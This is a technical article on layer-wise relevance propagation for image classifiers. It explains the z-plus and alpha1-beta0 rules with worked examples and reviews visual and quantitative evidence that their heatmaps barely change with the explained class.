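# Near-identical heatmaps for different classes from the z-plus and alpha1-beta0 rules of layer-wise relevance propagation

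## How relevance propagation makes a heatmap for a chosen class

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. For an image classifier, it divides the score of one class, such as "zebra", among the pixels of the image. Each pixel's share is called its relevance, and a heatmap displays these shares as a picture. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and other researchers soon applied it to text documents and recordings of brain activity. Making a heatmap requires choosing a class to explain and a rule for dividing the score. Several groups have reported that the choice of class makes almost no difference to the heatmap under one of the most used rules, called z-plus or alpha1-beta0.

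### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier of the relevant kind is a stack of layers, each a large set of simple units, or neurons. VGG-16, a network that recurs in the experiments on this question, has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It learned its weights from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A neuron $j$ takes the activations $x_i$ of neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, and adds up the results:

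$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is the constant bias. The last operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces a negative sum with zero. Every activation from a ReLU layer is therefore zero or positive, and the z-plus rule depends on this.

Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes input from the whole layer below, while a neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch, with the same weights used at every position. Pooling layers sit between groups of convolutional layers and reduce the resolution. VGG-16 uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window.

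The final layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU, so its outputs, the logits, can be negative. A softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. LRP normally starts from the logit. Bach and colleagues left the softmax out when they explained a classifier of handwritten digits, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, still explains the logit of the target class. Starting from the logit makes sense because the softmax probability of "zebra" falls when the logit of "elephant" rises, even if the zebra logit doesn't change.

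### The backward pass

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass, which fixes the activation of every neuron for the image in question. The backward pass then places the chosen class's logit on that class's output neuron, as its relevance, and zero on all the other output neurons. From there relevance moves down one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to each of its inputs $i$, and an input's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. Bach and colleagues require that a neuron pass on exactly what it has:

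$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}, \qquad \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j$$

If both equations hold everywhere, the relevances in each layer, down to the pixels, add up to the logit. This is called conservation of relevance. Under the basic rule, however, a neuron's bias absorbs or injects a fraction $b_j/z_j$ of the relevance, unless the user redistributes that remainder or bypasses the biases. Gu, Yang and Tresp bypass them in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged, and a max-pooling layer sends it only to the neuron that had the largest activation in its window.

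At the input layer, each pixel has three relevance values, one for each colour channel, and adding them gives a single number per pixel. For one of their heatmaps, Bach and colleagues divided every value by the largest absolute value, so that the results lay between −1 and 1. A common colour scheme then shows positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. The rescaling removes information about the size of the logit, so classes with logits of 20 and 2 get equally bright heatmaps that can differ only in pattern.

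Whether heatmaps for different classes differ in pattern depends on the redistribution rule, and conservation alone does not guarantee it. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by its constraints and left the rule open, so many rules qualify. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two deliberately silly examples, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. Both conserve the score, but after rescaling, each would produce the same heatmap for every class with a positive score.

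### The redistribution rules

The basic rule, LRP-z, shares out a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions of its inputs:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

An input that pushed against the neuron's sum receives relevance of the opposite sign. In ReLU networks without biases the resulting heatmap equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by the input, pixel by pixel. The weakness of the rule is its denominator. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the messages can grow without bound. Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. One adds a small constant to the denominator, at the price of some lost relevance. The other, the alpha-beta rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

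$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \ge 0$$

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts of each contribution. Both fractions are positive, since the second divides one negative number by another, and each sums to 1 over the inputs. A neuron therefore sends out $\alpha R_j$ in positive shares and $-\beta R_j$ in negative ones, for a total of $R_j$. The usual settings are alpha2-beta1 and alpha1-beta0. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) recommends alpha2-beta1 because it gives sharp heatmaps and can show contradicting evidence.

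Papers differ on the sign of beta. Bach and colleagues put a plus between the two fractions and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their alpha2-beta1 means α = 2 and β = −1. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) and the software paper *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) also use the plus. The two conventions are arithmetically equivalent, but using α = 2 and β = 1 in the formula with the plus would triple the total relevance at every layer. All settings named below follow the minus convention. The choice does not affect alpha1-beta0, because beta is zero.

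The z-plus rule keeps only the inputs with positive weights:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j$$

After a ReLU, the z-plus rule is the same as alpha1-beta0 except when there is a positive bias. With β = 0, only the positive contributions $(x_i w_{ij})^+$ remain. Since the ReLU output $x_i$ is never negative, a contribution can be positive only where the weight is positive, so $(x_i w_{ij})^+ = x_i w_{ij}^+$. Bach and colleagues included the positive part of the bias in the denominator of the alpha-beta rule, but z-plus has no bias term, so a positive bias makes the two rules differ unless the user leaves it out. A negative bias has no positive part, so it doesn't make them differ.

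Two other methods give the same formula. Deep Taylor Decomposition, the subject of the paper by Montavon and colleagues, treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and looks for a root point, a nearby set of inputs at which that function is zero. Each input then receives its first-order term in a Taylor expansion around the root. Suppose that the relevance is the neuron's activation times a positive constant $c_j$, and that the search for the root shrinks only the positively weighted inputs, each by the same fraction $t$. Input $i$ then changes by $t x_i$ if its weight is positive and not at all otherwise, so its term is $t c_j x_i w_{ij}^+$. The terms must add up to $R_j$, which fixes $t$, and substituting that value gives the z-plus formula.

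Excitation Backprop comes from models of visual attention. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes a random walk that starts at the chosen class's output neuron and steps down through the layers. From neuron $j$, the walk moves to input $i$ with a probability proportional to $x_i w_{ij}$ if the weight is positive, and it never follows a negative weight. The resulting map shows the probability that the walk passes through each location, called the marginal winning probability (MWP). Samek and colleagues pointed out that the method's backward step is the z-plus rule, and hence alpha1-beta0. The walk starts with probability 1 and LRP starts with the logit, so their maps differ in scale, but this difference disappears when the maps are displayed. Findings about any one of these methods are therefore relevant to the others, at least for layers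 where they share the rule.

They need not share it at the pixels. Image data often reach the network with the average colour subtracted, so pixel values can be negative, and then z-plus and alpha1-beta0 part company: a pixel value of −2 with a weight of −3 contributes +6, which alpha1-beta0 counts and z-plus omits. Montavon and colleagues derived a separate rule for this layer, the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule, in which $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take:

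$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

The numerator is $(x_i - l_i) w_{ij}$ for a positive weight and $(x_i - h_i) w_{ij}$ for a negative weight. Neither can be negative, so positive relevance stays positive. Gu and colleagues use this rule in the first convolutional layer and z-plus in all the others. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe an alternative, the flat rule, which spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping at a layer above the pixels and summing over its channels, which is why Excitation Backprop maps taken from high layers look coarse.

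### One step with numbers

For example, a neuron might have three inputs and no bias. The inputs are ReLU activations, and all three are positive, but the third has a negative weight, so its contribution is negative. The contributions are 6, 3 and −3, which add up to the neuron's activation of 6. The neuron receives a relevance of 12 from the layers above.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
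|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| Weight | 3 | 1 | −3 | |
| Contribution | 6 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Relevance under LRP-z | 12 | 6 | −6 | 12 |
| Relevance under alpha1-beta0 (z-plus) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Relevance under alpha2-beta1 | 16 | 8 | −12 | 12 |

LRP-z divides each contribution by their sum, 6, and multiplies by the neuron's relevance, 12. Under alpha1-beta0, the first two inputs, whose positive contributions total 9, split the relevance in the ratio 6 to 3, and the third input gets nothing. Under alpha2-beta1, the first two inputs share twice the neuron's relevance in the same ratio, and the third, as the only negative contributor, gets −12. All three rules conserve the total and give the first input twice as much as the second, but they differ in how much negative relevance they assign. LRP-z can be treated as an alpha-beta rule whose α and β vary from neuron to neuron.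 Here α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, because the positive contributions are 1.5 times the sum and the negative contribution is half the sum in magnitude.

If the third weight is instead −8.9, the contributions sum to only 0.1, and LRP-z sends out 720, 360 and −1,068. The two alpha-beta rows do not change. Bach and colleagues designed the rule for this stability, but its drawback under z-plus is that the strength of an opposing input has no effect on this step. Negative weights still affect a z-plus heatmap indirectly, through the forward pass. If the third weight were below −9, for example, the neuron's activation would be zero, and z-plus would give it no relevance to pass on.

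### Changing the class

Each layer's step is linear in the relevance that arrives from above, so a matrix can represent it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the z-plus rule in this way. Let $Z_l^+$ hold the shares $x_i w_{ij}^+ / \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+$ for layer $l$, with the pixel rule's shares in $Z_1^+$ if the first layer has a rule of its own. The pixel relevances for class $k$ are then

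$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the starting vector, with the logit of class $k$ in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrices depend on the image and on the network's weights. None of them depends on $k$. Two classes' backward passes on one image therefore differ only in the starting vector.

Multiplying $v_k$ by the last matrix selects one of its columns. In VGG-16 this column has 4,096 entries, one for each neuron in the last hidden layer, and each entry gives that neuron's share of the positive support for class $k$. "Zebra" and "elephant" have different columns because their weights in the final layer differ. The remaining operations are identical for both classes. The size of the logit only scales the result, and rescaling for display removes this effect, but a negative logit reverses the sign of every pixel, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn. Like z-plus,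 LRP-z and alpha2-beta1 each use one chain of matrices for all classes, though some entries in their matrices are negative. A shared chain can still produce different heatmaps from different starting vectors.

The papers by Zhang and Gu both use a photograph of a zebra and an elephant as a test case. Gu and colleagues say that the objects visible in a heatmap should ideally be those of the chosen class, so the heatmap for "zebra" should be bright on the zebra and the one for "elephant" bright on the elephant. Under z-plus, where a positive logit can produce no negative relevance, the other animal should be close to blank; under a signed rule it might turn blue, as evidence against the class. Some overlap would be reasonable, since a classifier can also use the surroundings. Bach and colleagues mention sky as a clue for aeroplanes, and dry grass could well count towards both animals. Similar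 heatmaps for two breeds of dog would also be unsurprising on a picture of a single dog, where most of the evidence is common to both. But a zebra and an elephant occupy different pixels, so the bright region ought to move when the explained class changes from one to the other.

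## Side-by-side heatmaps for different classes

The most direct check for class-insensitivity is to compare one photograph's heatmaps for two classes side by side. Zhang and colleagues published such a figure in 2016, and other groups followed with more networks and pairs of classes. Most of the figures come from networks trained on ImageNet, and four of the papers use the same scene of a zebra and an elephant.

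### A zebra and an elephant

Zhang and colleagues used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier with more layers than VGG-16. They resized the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and made two MWP maps, the plain maps of Excitation Backprop, one for "zebra" and one for "elephant". They reported that the elephant map did not successfully suppress the zebra, but they did not call the two maps alike or mention any fault in the zebra map. They used the figure to introduce their contrastive map, in which the elephant stands out better.

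In another figure in the same paper, however, the maps clearly depend on the tag. They come from a different classifier, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 6 million web images to predict about 18,000 tags. On a photograph of two adults and a child, the maps for "chair", "glass", "boy", "man" and "woman" each highlight the matching object or person. The map for "couple" covers both adults, while the map for "father" falls mostly on the child. But it is unclear from the caption whether these are plain or contrastive maps, so they are poor evidence about how the plain rule behaves.

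Gu and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2018. They ran VGG-16 on several photographs of zebras and elephants together, including one with a herd of each, and explained the classes "zebra" and "African elephant" with the z-plus rule in every layer above the first. They call the resulting maps the same for the two classes in the text, and almost the same in the caption. Each map showed both the zebras and the elephants. The difference from Zhang's result could come from the network, from the images, or from carrying the relevance down to the pixels instead of stopping at a higher layer. The figures do not show which of these is responsible.

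Kohlbrenner and colleagues include the same two classes in their appendix, again with VGG-16, and report the logits, 16.87 for "zebra" and 16.28 for "African elephant". Both logits are above 16 and they differ by less than 4%, so VGG-16 evidently found strong support for both animals. This rules out the explanation that the maps look alike because the network detected only the zebra. Because the logits are nearly equal, the two maps also start from almost the same amount of relevance, so rescaling them for display hides very little.

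In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) partially replicated the comparison by Gu and colleagues. They used VGG-16 with the same rules and chose photographs to match the earlier ones, but explained only the class "zebra" on them. The LRP maps also marked the other animal and many regions of the background. Iwana and colleagues concluded that LRP finds the "general salience" of the objects but cannot separate out the target class. Their figure has no elephant map, so it cannot show that the maps for two classes coincide, but it does confirm one half of the earlier comparison, that a z-plus map for "zebra" highlights much more than the zebra.

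Iwana and colleagues repeated the exercise on three other ImageNet networks. ResNet152 and DenseNet121 gave results similar to those on VGG-16, but InceptionV3 produced very sparse relevance maps, which they suggest may be due to its complex structure. The figure is some evidence that the problem extends beyond VGG-16, but "zebra" was again the only target, so it doesn't compare heatmaps for different classes. For photographs of other subjects, including a spider's web, a submarine and a banjo, they explained the correct label and wrote more cautiously that LRP seemed "at times" to identify only general salience.

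### Top predictions and randomly chosen classes

Most ImageNet photographs have a single main subject, and for these Gu and colleagues compared heatmaps for the network's highest-scoring classes. They used images from the ImageNet validation set and three pretrained networks from torchvision, PyTorch's vision library: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. They made four heatmaps for each image. Three each explained one of the top three classes, and the fourth explained ten classes together, drawn at random from the hundred highest-scoring ones to ensure that the propagated score was positive.

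On all three networks, the maps for different classes were "almost identical", even the map for the random classes. The maps did vary by image and by network. In each photograph, they followed the foreground object. AlexNet's maps were blurry, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the network's limited expressive power. VGG-16's were sharper than GoogLeNet's because VGG-16 has only max-pooling layers, whereas GoogLeNet also has a few average-pooling layers, which spread relevance evenly over their inputs.

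The maps for the top three classes are weak evidence on their own, since a network's top three guesses for a picture of one dog could easily be three breeds. The random classes were meant to meet this objection, but only partly do. Since the backward pass is linear, a map for ten classes is the sum of ten single-class maps. What the ten maps share adds up, while their differences tend to average out, so the sum could resemble the top class's map even if some of the ten did not. Classes from the top hundred may also be related to the picture. Iwana and colleagues count about 60 kinds of bird in ImageNet, and many of these could well be in the top hundred for a photograph of a bird. A map for one plainly unrelated class would have been a harder test.

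The GoogLeNet panel also deserves less weight than the other two. Gu and colleagues later left this network out of their numerical results because zero-padding, the border of zeros added around each convolutional layer's input, strongly influenced the output and produced faulty maps. Gu's doctoral thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2022), reprints the VGG-16 panel and repeats the finding, but it adds no new images and so does not count as a second observation.

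### Cats, dogs, ties and sunglasses

The main figure of Kohlbrenner and colleagues is better designed than these because it includes a control. They explained the classes "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" for a photograph of a cat and a dog, using a VGG-16 from the Keras model collection. When they applied alpha1-beta0 to every layer, the maps for the two classes marked the same areas. They then made maps for the same photograph, network and classes with composite LRP, which treats the layers near the output differently. Those maps separated the animals. Some highlighted the fur pattern that supports "tiger cat", and they could mark contradicting regions in blue. VGG-16 therefore had information that distinguished the cat from the dog, but the uniform use of alpha1-beta0 did not show it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that the network learned to distinguish the animals even though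 each training image had only one label.

The problem does not seem specific to one rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the maps from three other methods in the same figure as hardly any better at distinguishing the classes: LRP-z, Guided Backprop (a gradient method that blocks negative signals on the way back) and PatternAttribution (which learns its backward pass from data). The LRP-z maps, though, were so intricate that they would be difficult to compare by eye. Two noisy textures can look equally meaningless and still differ at most pixels, so visual comparison is less reliable for LRP-z than for alpha1-beta0, whose maps are smooth enough to compare.

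The appendix has five further pairs, each with its logits:

| Classes explained | Logit of the first | Logit of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Bernese mountain dog, French bulldog | 10.42 | 2.47 |
| Persian cat, Siamese cat | 11.12 | 19.28 |
| Zebra, African elephant | 16.87 | 16.28 |
| Sunglasses, Windsor tie | 7.54 | 9.92 |
| Sunglasses, Windsor tie (another photograph) | 8.87 | 10.26 |

All ten logits are positive, so none of these maps has the sign reversal that a negative logit causes. Some similarity is reasonable between the maps for the two dog breeds, and between those for the two cat breeds. Similar maps for a tie and a pair of sunglasses would be stronger evidence that the maps depend little on the class, because the two objects have little in common and are worn on different parts of the body.

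Gu, Iwana and their colleagues were each proposing a replacement for standard LRP. Kohlbrenner's co-authors include Binder and Samek, who had helped to invent LRP, and their paper cites Gu's to support the statement that alpha-beta maps look pleasing but lack class discrimination. Two of the method's developers therefore accepted the criticism of its uniform use, although they too had an alternative to recommend.

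### Eight neurons in a hidden layer

LRP can start from any neuron, not only from a class's output. Gu and colleagues applied the z-plus rule to eight active neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, using a photograph that the network classified as a toyshop. Every neuron in this layer receives input from the whole image, so differences in position could not make the maps differ. The eight maps were almost identical.

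To check whether the neurons were all responding to the same thing, Gu and colleagues made contrastive maps, subtracting from each neuron's map a second one made with the neuron's weights reversed in sign. The maps now highlighted different toys. Six highlighted the lion, the gorilla, the monkey, the elephant's eye, the bird and the panda respectively, and the other two both highlighted the tiger.

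They then tested whether these differences were real. For each neuron, they found the brightest point of its contrastive map and replaced the 9 by 9 pixels around it with their average values over the dataset. They ran the altered image through the network and recorded how all eight activations changed. Covering a neuron's own patch markedly reduced its activation, often more than covering any other patch did, and sometimes switched the neuron off. The two tiger neurons shared a patch, and their activations changed similarly. Other neurons and other patch sizes gave similar results.

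This experiment is the most informative part of Gu and colleagues' visual evidence because it does not rely on anyone's idea of where the evidence for a class ought to be. Covering different parts of the picture affected different neurons, so the neurons depended on different pixels, but the z-plus maps did not show this. The backward passes started in the first fully connected layer and did not go through the two layers above it. Whatever makes the maps coincide can therefore act in the lower part of the network, although the upper layers could add to it when the explanation starts from a class. However, the detailed results cover only one photograph, and Gu and colleagues had nothing to compare them with because they knew of no earlier work on differences between neurons within one decision.

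### Adversarial images, land cover and object detection

*Heat and Blur* (2020) uses the similarity between heatmaps for different classes to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The defence needs a heatmap that stays on the real object even when the network predicts the wrong class. A figure in the paper compares four heatmaps per image, two from the original and two from the adversarial version. In each pair, one map is for the top prediction and the other is for another class picked at random from the top five. The maps are almost identical across output neurons, and the brightest pixels are still on the true object after the attack.

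The demonstration is striking because the adversarial target can be a class unrelated to the picture, but it supports the claim about z-plus only indirectly. The maps in the figure are a variant that shows the absolute value of each pixel's relevance. Under a signed rule, a zebra that counts for "zebra" and against "elephant" would be positive in one map and negative in the other, but absolute values would make it bright in both. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the display.

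A satellite-imagery figure in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) can look similar to these comparisons, but it concerns a different problem. It shows ResNet-18 heatmaps for two land-cover classes, "agricultural land" and "urban land", on one image with a ground resolution of half a metre. The values ranged from 0 to 0.02 in the agricultural map and from 0 to 0.18 in the urban map before both were rescaled to between 0 and 1. Klotz and colleagues do not call the maps alike, and they attribute the ninefold difference to area. The two classes had about equal scores, so each had about the same relevance to distribute, but the relevance for agricultural land was spread over a much larger region.

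This explanation assumes that each class's relevance falls mainly on the land belonging to that class, which is the opposite of class-insensitivity. The value ranges fit that assumption. Two maps with the same pattern and the same total must have the same maximum, and here one maximum was nine times the other. A single extreme pixel could produce that gap, so the argument is only suggestive. However, the LRP maps in this study did not separate classes especially well. On a test that uses structural similarity (SSIM) to compare the maps of a target and a non-target class, LRP scored lowest of five explanation methods on two datasets and tied for lowest on a third.

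Klotz and colleagues applied the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, in the first third of the network. They used LRP with a small constant in the denominator in the middle third and LRP-z in the last. Because they did not use z-plus throughout, their figure neither supports nor contradicts the reports about z-plus on VGG-16.

Gibaru and Nyiri (November 2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, listed dependence on the explained class as one of the properties that distinguish LRP rules on VGG-16. They also applied z-plus to 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs and found that the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. A heatmap that highlights a dog's head looks like a sensible explanation of "dog", but we need a heatmap for another class to tell whether the head would be highlighted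 anyway. Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019), in *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, adapted the contrastive approach to a network that locates and labels objects in one pass.

### How far the eye can be trusted

A few images can show that a z-plus map doesn't always reflect the chosen class, but not how often the maps coincide. The researchers chose the few photographs printed in each paper, and they had a reason to choose clear failures, because the figures motivate a remedy: contrastive maps for Zhang and Gu, a softmax-based variant for Iwana, and composite LRP for Kohlbrenner. Gu and colleagues mention a large number of images with several objects, but they report only that the contrastive maps were always class-discriminative, and give no count of how often the plain maps failed.

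A programming error is unlikely to explain the agreement between the reports, because three separate implementations would have to share the same bug. Zhang and colleagues worked in the Caffe framework, Gu and colleagues wrote their own version of LRP in PyTorch, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues used iNNvestigate, a toolbox built on Keras and TensorFlow, for VGG-16.

The colours are a more serious limitation because they can hide small differences between maps. Suppose that a pixel on the zebra has a relevance of 1.0 in the zebra map and 0.9 in the elephant map, and that a pixel on the elephant has 0.9 and 1.0. Both maps have the same maximum, so rescaling leaves them as they are, and each pixel differs between the maps by only a tenth of the colour range. Few viewers would notice this in a picture full of edges. Subtracting the elephant map from the zebra map leaves +0.1 on the zebra and −0.1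 on the elephant, and after rescaling, these become the strongest red and the strongest blue. Gu and colleagues observed this kind of pattern. The pixels specific to a class receive more relevance in that class's map than in the maps of other classes, but pixels on prominent edges are bright in all of them. Maps that look almost identical can therefore still have small, systematic differences that carry information about the class.

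Rescaling can also make nearly identical maps look different. Gu et al. and Klotz et al. both warn that when the largest value sets the scale, one noisy pixel can dim the rest of a map. Two maps that agree everywhere except at that pixel would then differ visibly in brightness, and a reader might take the difference as evidence that the class matters.

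## Measured similarity between the heatmaps of two classes

Comparing heatmaps numerically can reveal differences that a colour scheme hides, and it can cover far more images than a printed figure. Sixt and colleagues made the most direct measurements for the z-plus rule, first on one photograph and then on 200. Their results depend partly on how they scaled the maps and which similarity measure they chose.

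### One photograph

Sixt and colleagues applied alpha1-beta0 to VGG-16 to compute heatmaps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other, and reported an L1 norm of 0.000371 for the difference. They do not say whether this is the sum of the absolute values over all pixels, which is the usual definition, or that sum divided by the number of pixels, which some researchers use.

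The two readings differ by a factor of about 50,000, the number of pixels in VGG-16's usual 224-by-224 input. If the figure is a mean, the average pixel differed by 0.04% of the brightness range, about a tenth of the step between neighbouring shades on an ordinary screen. If it is a sum, the average difference was about 7 billionths, close to the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, and no pixel can have differed by more than 0.000371. But the colour bar beside the difference map has a mark at −0.005, which in magnitude is more than thirteen times that limit. The figure is therefore more likely a mean, although a colour bar can extend beyond the values in its picture.

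A mean difference can also be small because most of each map is dark. If each map had an average brightness of 0.01, two maps with no bright pixels in common would have a mean difference of only 0.02. The colour bar is some evidence against this explanation here. If the bar fits the data, even the pixels that differed most differed by roughly half a percent of the range, which is too little for a viewer to see.

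### Two hundred photographs and a random class

For the larger test, Sixt and colleagues used structural similarity (SSIM), a measure from image processing. A program moves a small window across both maps, computes a score at each position, and averages the scores. For the window's contents $A$ and $B$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{k_1 + 2\, m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k_2 + 2\, s_{AB}}{k_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

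Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean values in the window, $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances, and $s_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be bright at the same pixels. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. The first factor compares overall brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical maps score 1, unrelated patterns score about 0, and the score is negative if one map is bright where the other is dark.

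In the random-logit test, Sixt and colleagues took 200 images from the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they made one heatmap for the true class and one for a randomly drawn class, then computed the SSIM between the two. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods based on z-plus, which include alpha1-beta0 and Deep Taylor Decomposition. It was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the methods that responded to the change of class, including LRP-z. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50, a deeper network.

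Drawing the second class at random from all 1,000 addresses an objection to the visual comparisons by Gu and colleagues, who took their random classes from the network's hundred highest-scoring ones. A class drawn from all 1,000 will seldom have much to do with the photograph. If the photograph shows a dog, the second class could be "submarine" or "banjo", and the evidence for "submarine" is very unlikely to be spread over the dog in the same proportions as the evidence for the dog's breed.

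Nobody knows what the correct map for "submarine" would look like on an image with no submarine, so the test can only show whether the map changes with the class. A method that assigned relevance at random would pass it.

Scores from 0.4 to 0.8 are also hard to interpret, because two maps can score 0.6 even if they have nothing in common on the object itself. Where both maps are nearly flat, as they often are over plain background, the constants dominate the formula and the score is close to 1. If three-fifths of the windows are like this and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.6.

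### Rescaling and sign

Each of the following invented maps has four pixels, whose relevances add up to the logit. Rescaling subtracts the lowest value from every pixel and divides by the range.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, logit 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Class B, logit 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Class C, logit −7 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Class A, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
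| Class B, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Class C, rescaled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

All three classes divide their relevance among the pixels in the same proportions. Every value in A is twice the corresponding value in B, so the SSIM between them, without its stabilizing constants, is 0.64 before rescaling and 1 after. Rescaling is reasonable when the question is whether two patterns differ.

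Class C's map is inverted because its most negative pixel becomes the darkest. Its SSIM with A's map is about −0.97, although the two maps differ only in sign and strength. Under z-plus, a negative logit inverts the whole map, and a randomly drawn class can easily have a negative logit. If many inverted maps had entered the random-logit test uncorrected, the z-plus methods could not have scored very close to 1. Sixt and colleagues describe a correction for such flips in their test with random weights. They may have also applied it in the random-logit test, or started each backward pass from a positive value.

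Two heatmaps can have a high SSIM and still differ slightly by class. Suppose the elephant map is 0.9 times as strong as the zebra map on the zebra, and the reverse holds on the elephant. In a window on either animal, both factors of the SSIM equal $2 \times 0.9 / (1 + 0.9^2) = 0.994$, so the score is 0.989. With a ratio of 0.995, the score would be 0.99997. Scores close to 1 thus support the claim that z-plus maps are nearly identical, but they do not rule out a faint class-specific signal.

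### Other measures and later studies

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) used a different measure of similarity, Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by brightness and compares the two rankings. The paper compared the maps for the most and least likely classes according to VGG-16. For Excitation Backprop, whose backward rule is z-plus, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer. The contrastive version of the method had the correlation closest to 0.

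This is good corroboration because the set-up was so different. Another group did the work with other software, and the least likely class is about as unrelated to the picture as a class can be. Rank correlation also avoids some of the scaling problems, because a single extreme pixel cannot dominate it and rescaling that preserves the order of the pixels does not change it. The sign cannot flip either, because Excitation Backprop starts from a probability of 1 instead of the logit. However, rank correlation gives the order of dim background pixels as much weight as that of bright ones.

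The correlation between two classes' maps of the same photograph depends on the method. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) reports the Pearson correlation between maps for the most and least likely classes, on two datasets and two pretrained networks. The correlations were near zero or negative for Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional layer's channels by their gradients, and for two methods that cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. Guided Backprop did worst, with almost identical maps for "cat" and "bed", so high similarity is not unique to z-plus.

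More recent studies have mostly used other measures. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, ran a random-logit test on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, VGG-11 and a vision transformer. They replaced SSIM with Pearson correlation, averaged the signed values over the images, and took the absolute value of the average. Averaging before taking the absolute value would be risky for z-plus. If a method gave the same pattern for both classes on every image, but with opposite signs on half of the images, the correlations of +1 and −1 would average to 0 and the method would look extremely class-sensitive. Satkiewicz and colleagues left the random-logit scores out of their ranking of methods.

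*CASE* (2025) avoids the flat background by comparing only the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps for the top two classes. It measures how much the two sets of pixels overlap. Grad-CAM and the related method AblationCAM often failed to separate the two classes on ResNet and VGG networks, whereas nearly all the methods separated them on DenseNet. The top two classes are often related, so this test is harder to pass than one with a random class, and some of the overlap may be legitimate.

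Klotz and colleagues were also concerned about legitimate overlap, since their satellite images often show several kinds of land cover. If one of these influences the scores of both classes, it will be bright in both heatmaps, and the heatmaps will be very similar even though they are correct. The same could happen on some ImageNet photographs, for example when grass raises the scores of two animal classes. But it is hard to see how such overlap could make the heatmaps for the true class and a random class nearly identical in general.

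### Randomizing the weights

Sixt and colleagues also ran an established check on explanation methods. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and after each step compared a new heatmap for the same image and class with the original. If the heatmap stays the same when the upper layers' weights are randomized, it cannot be a good guide to what those layers contributed.

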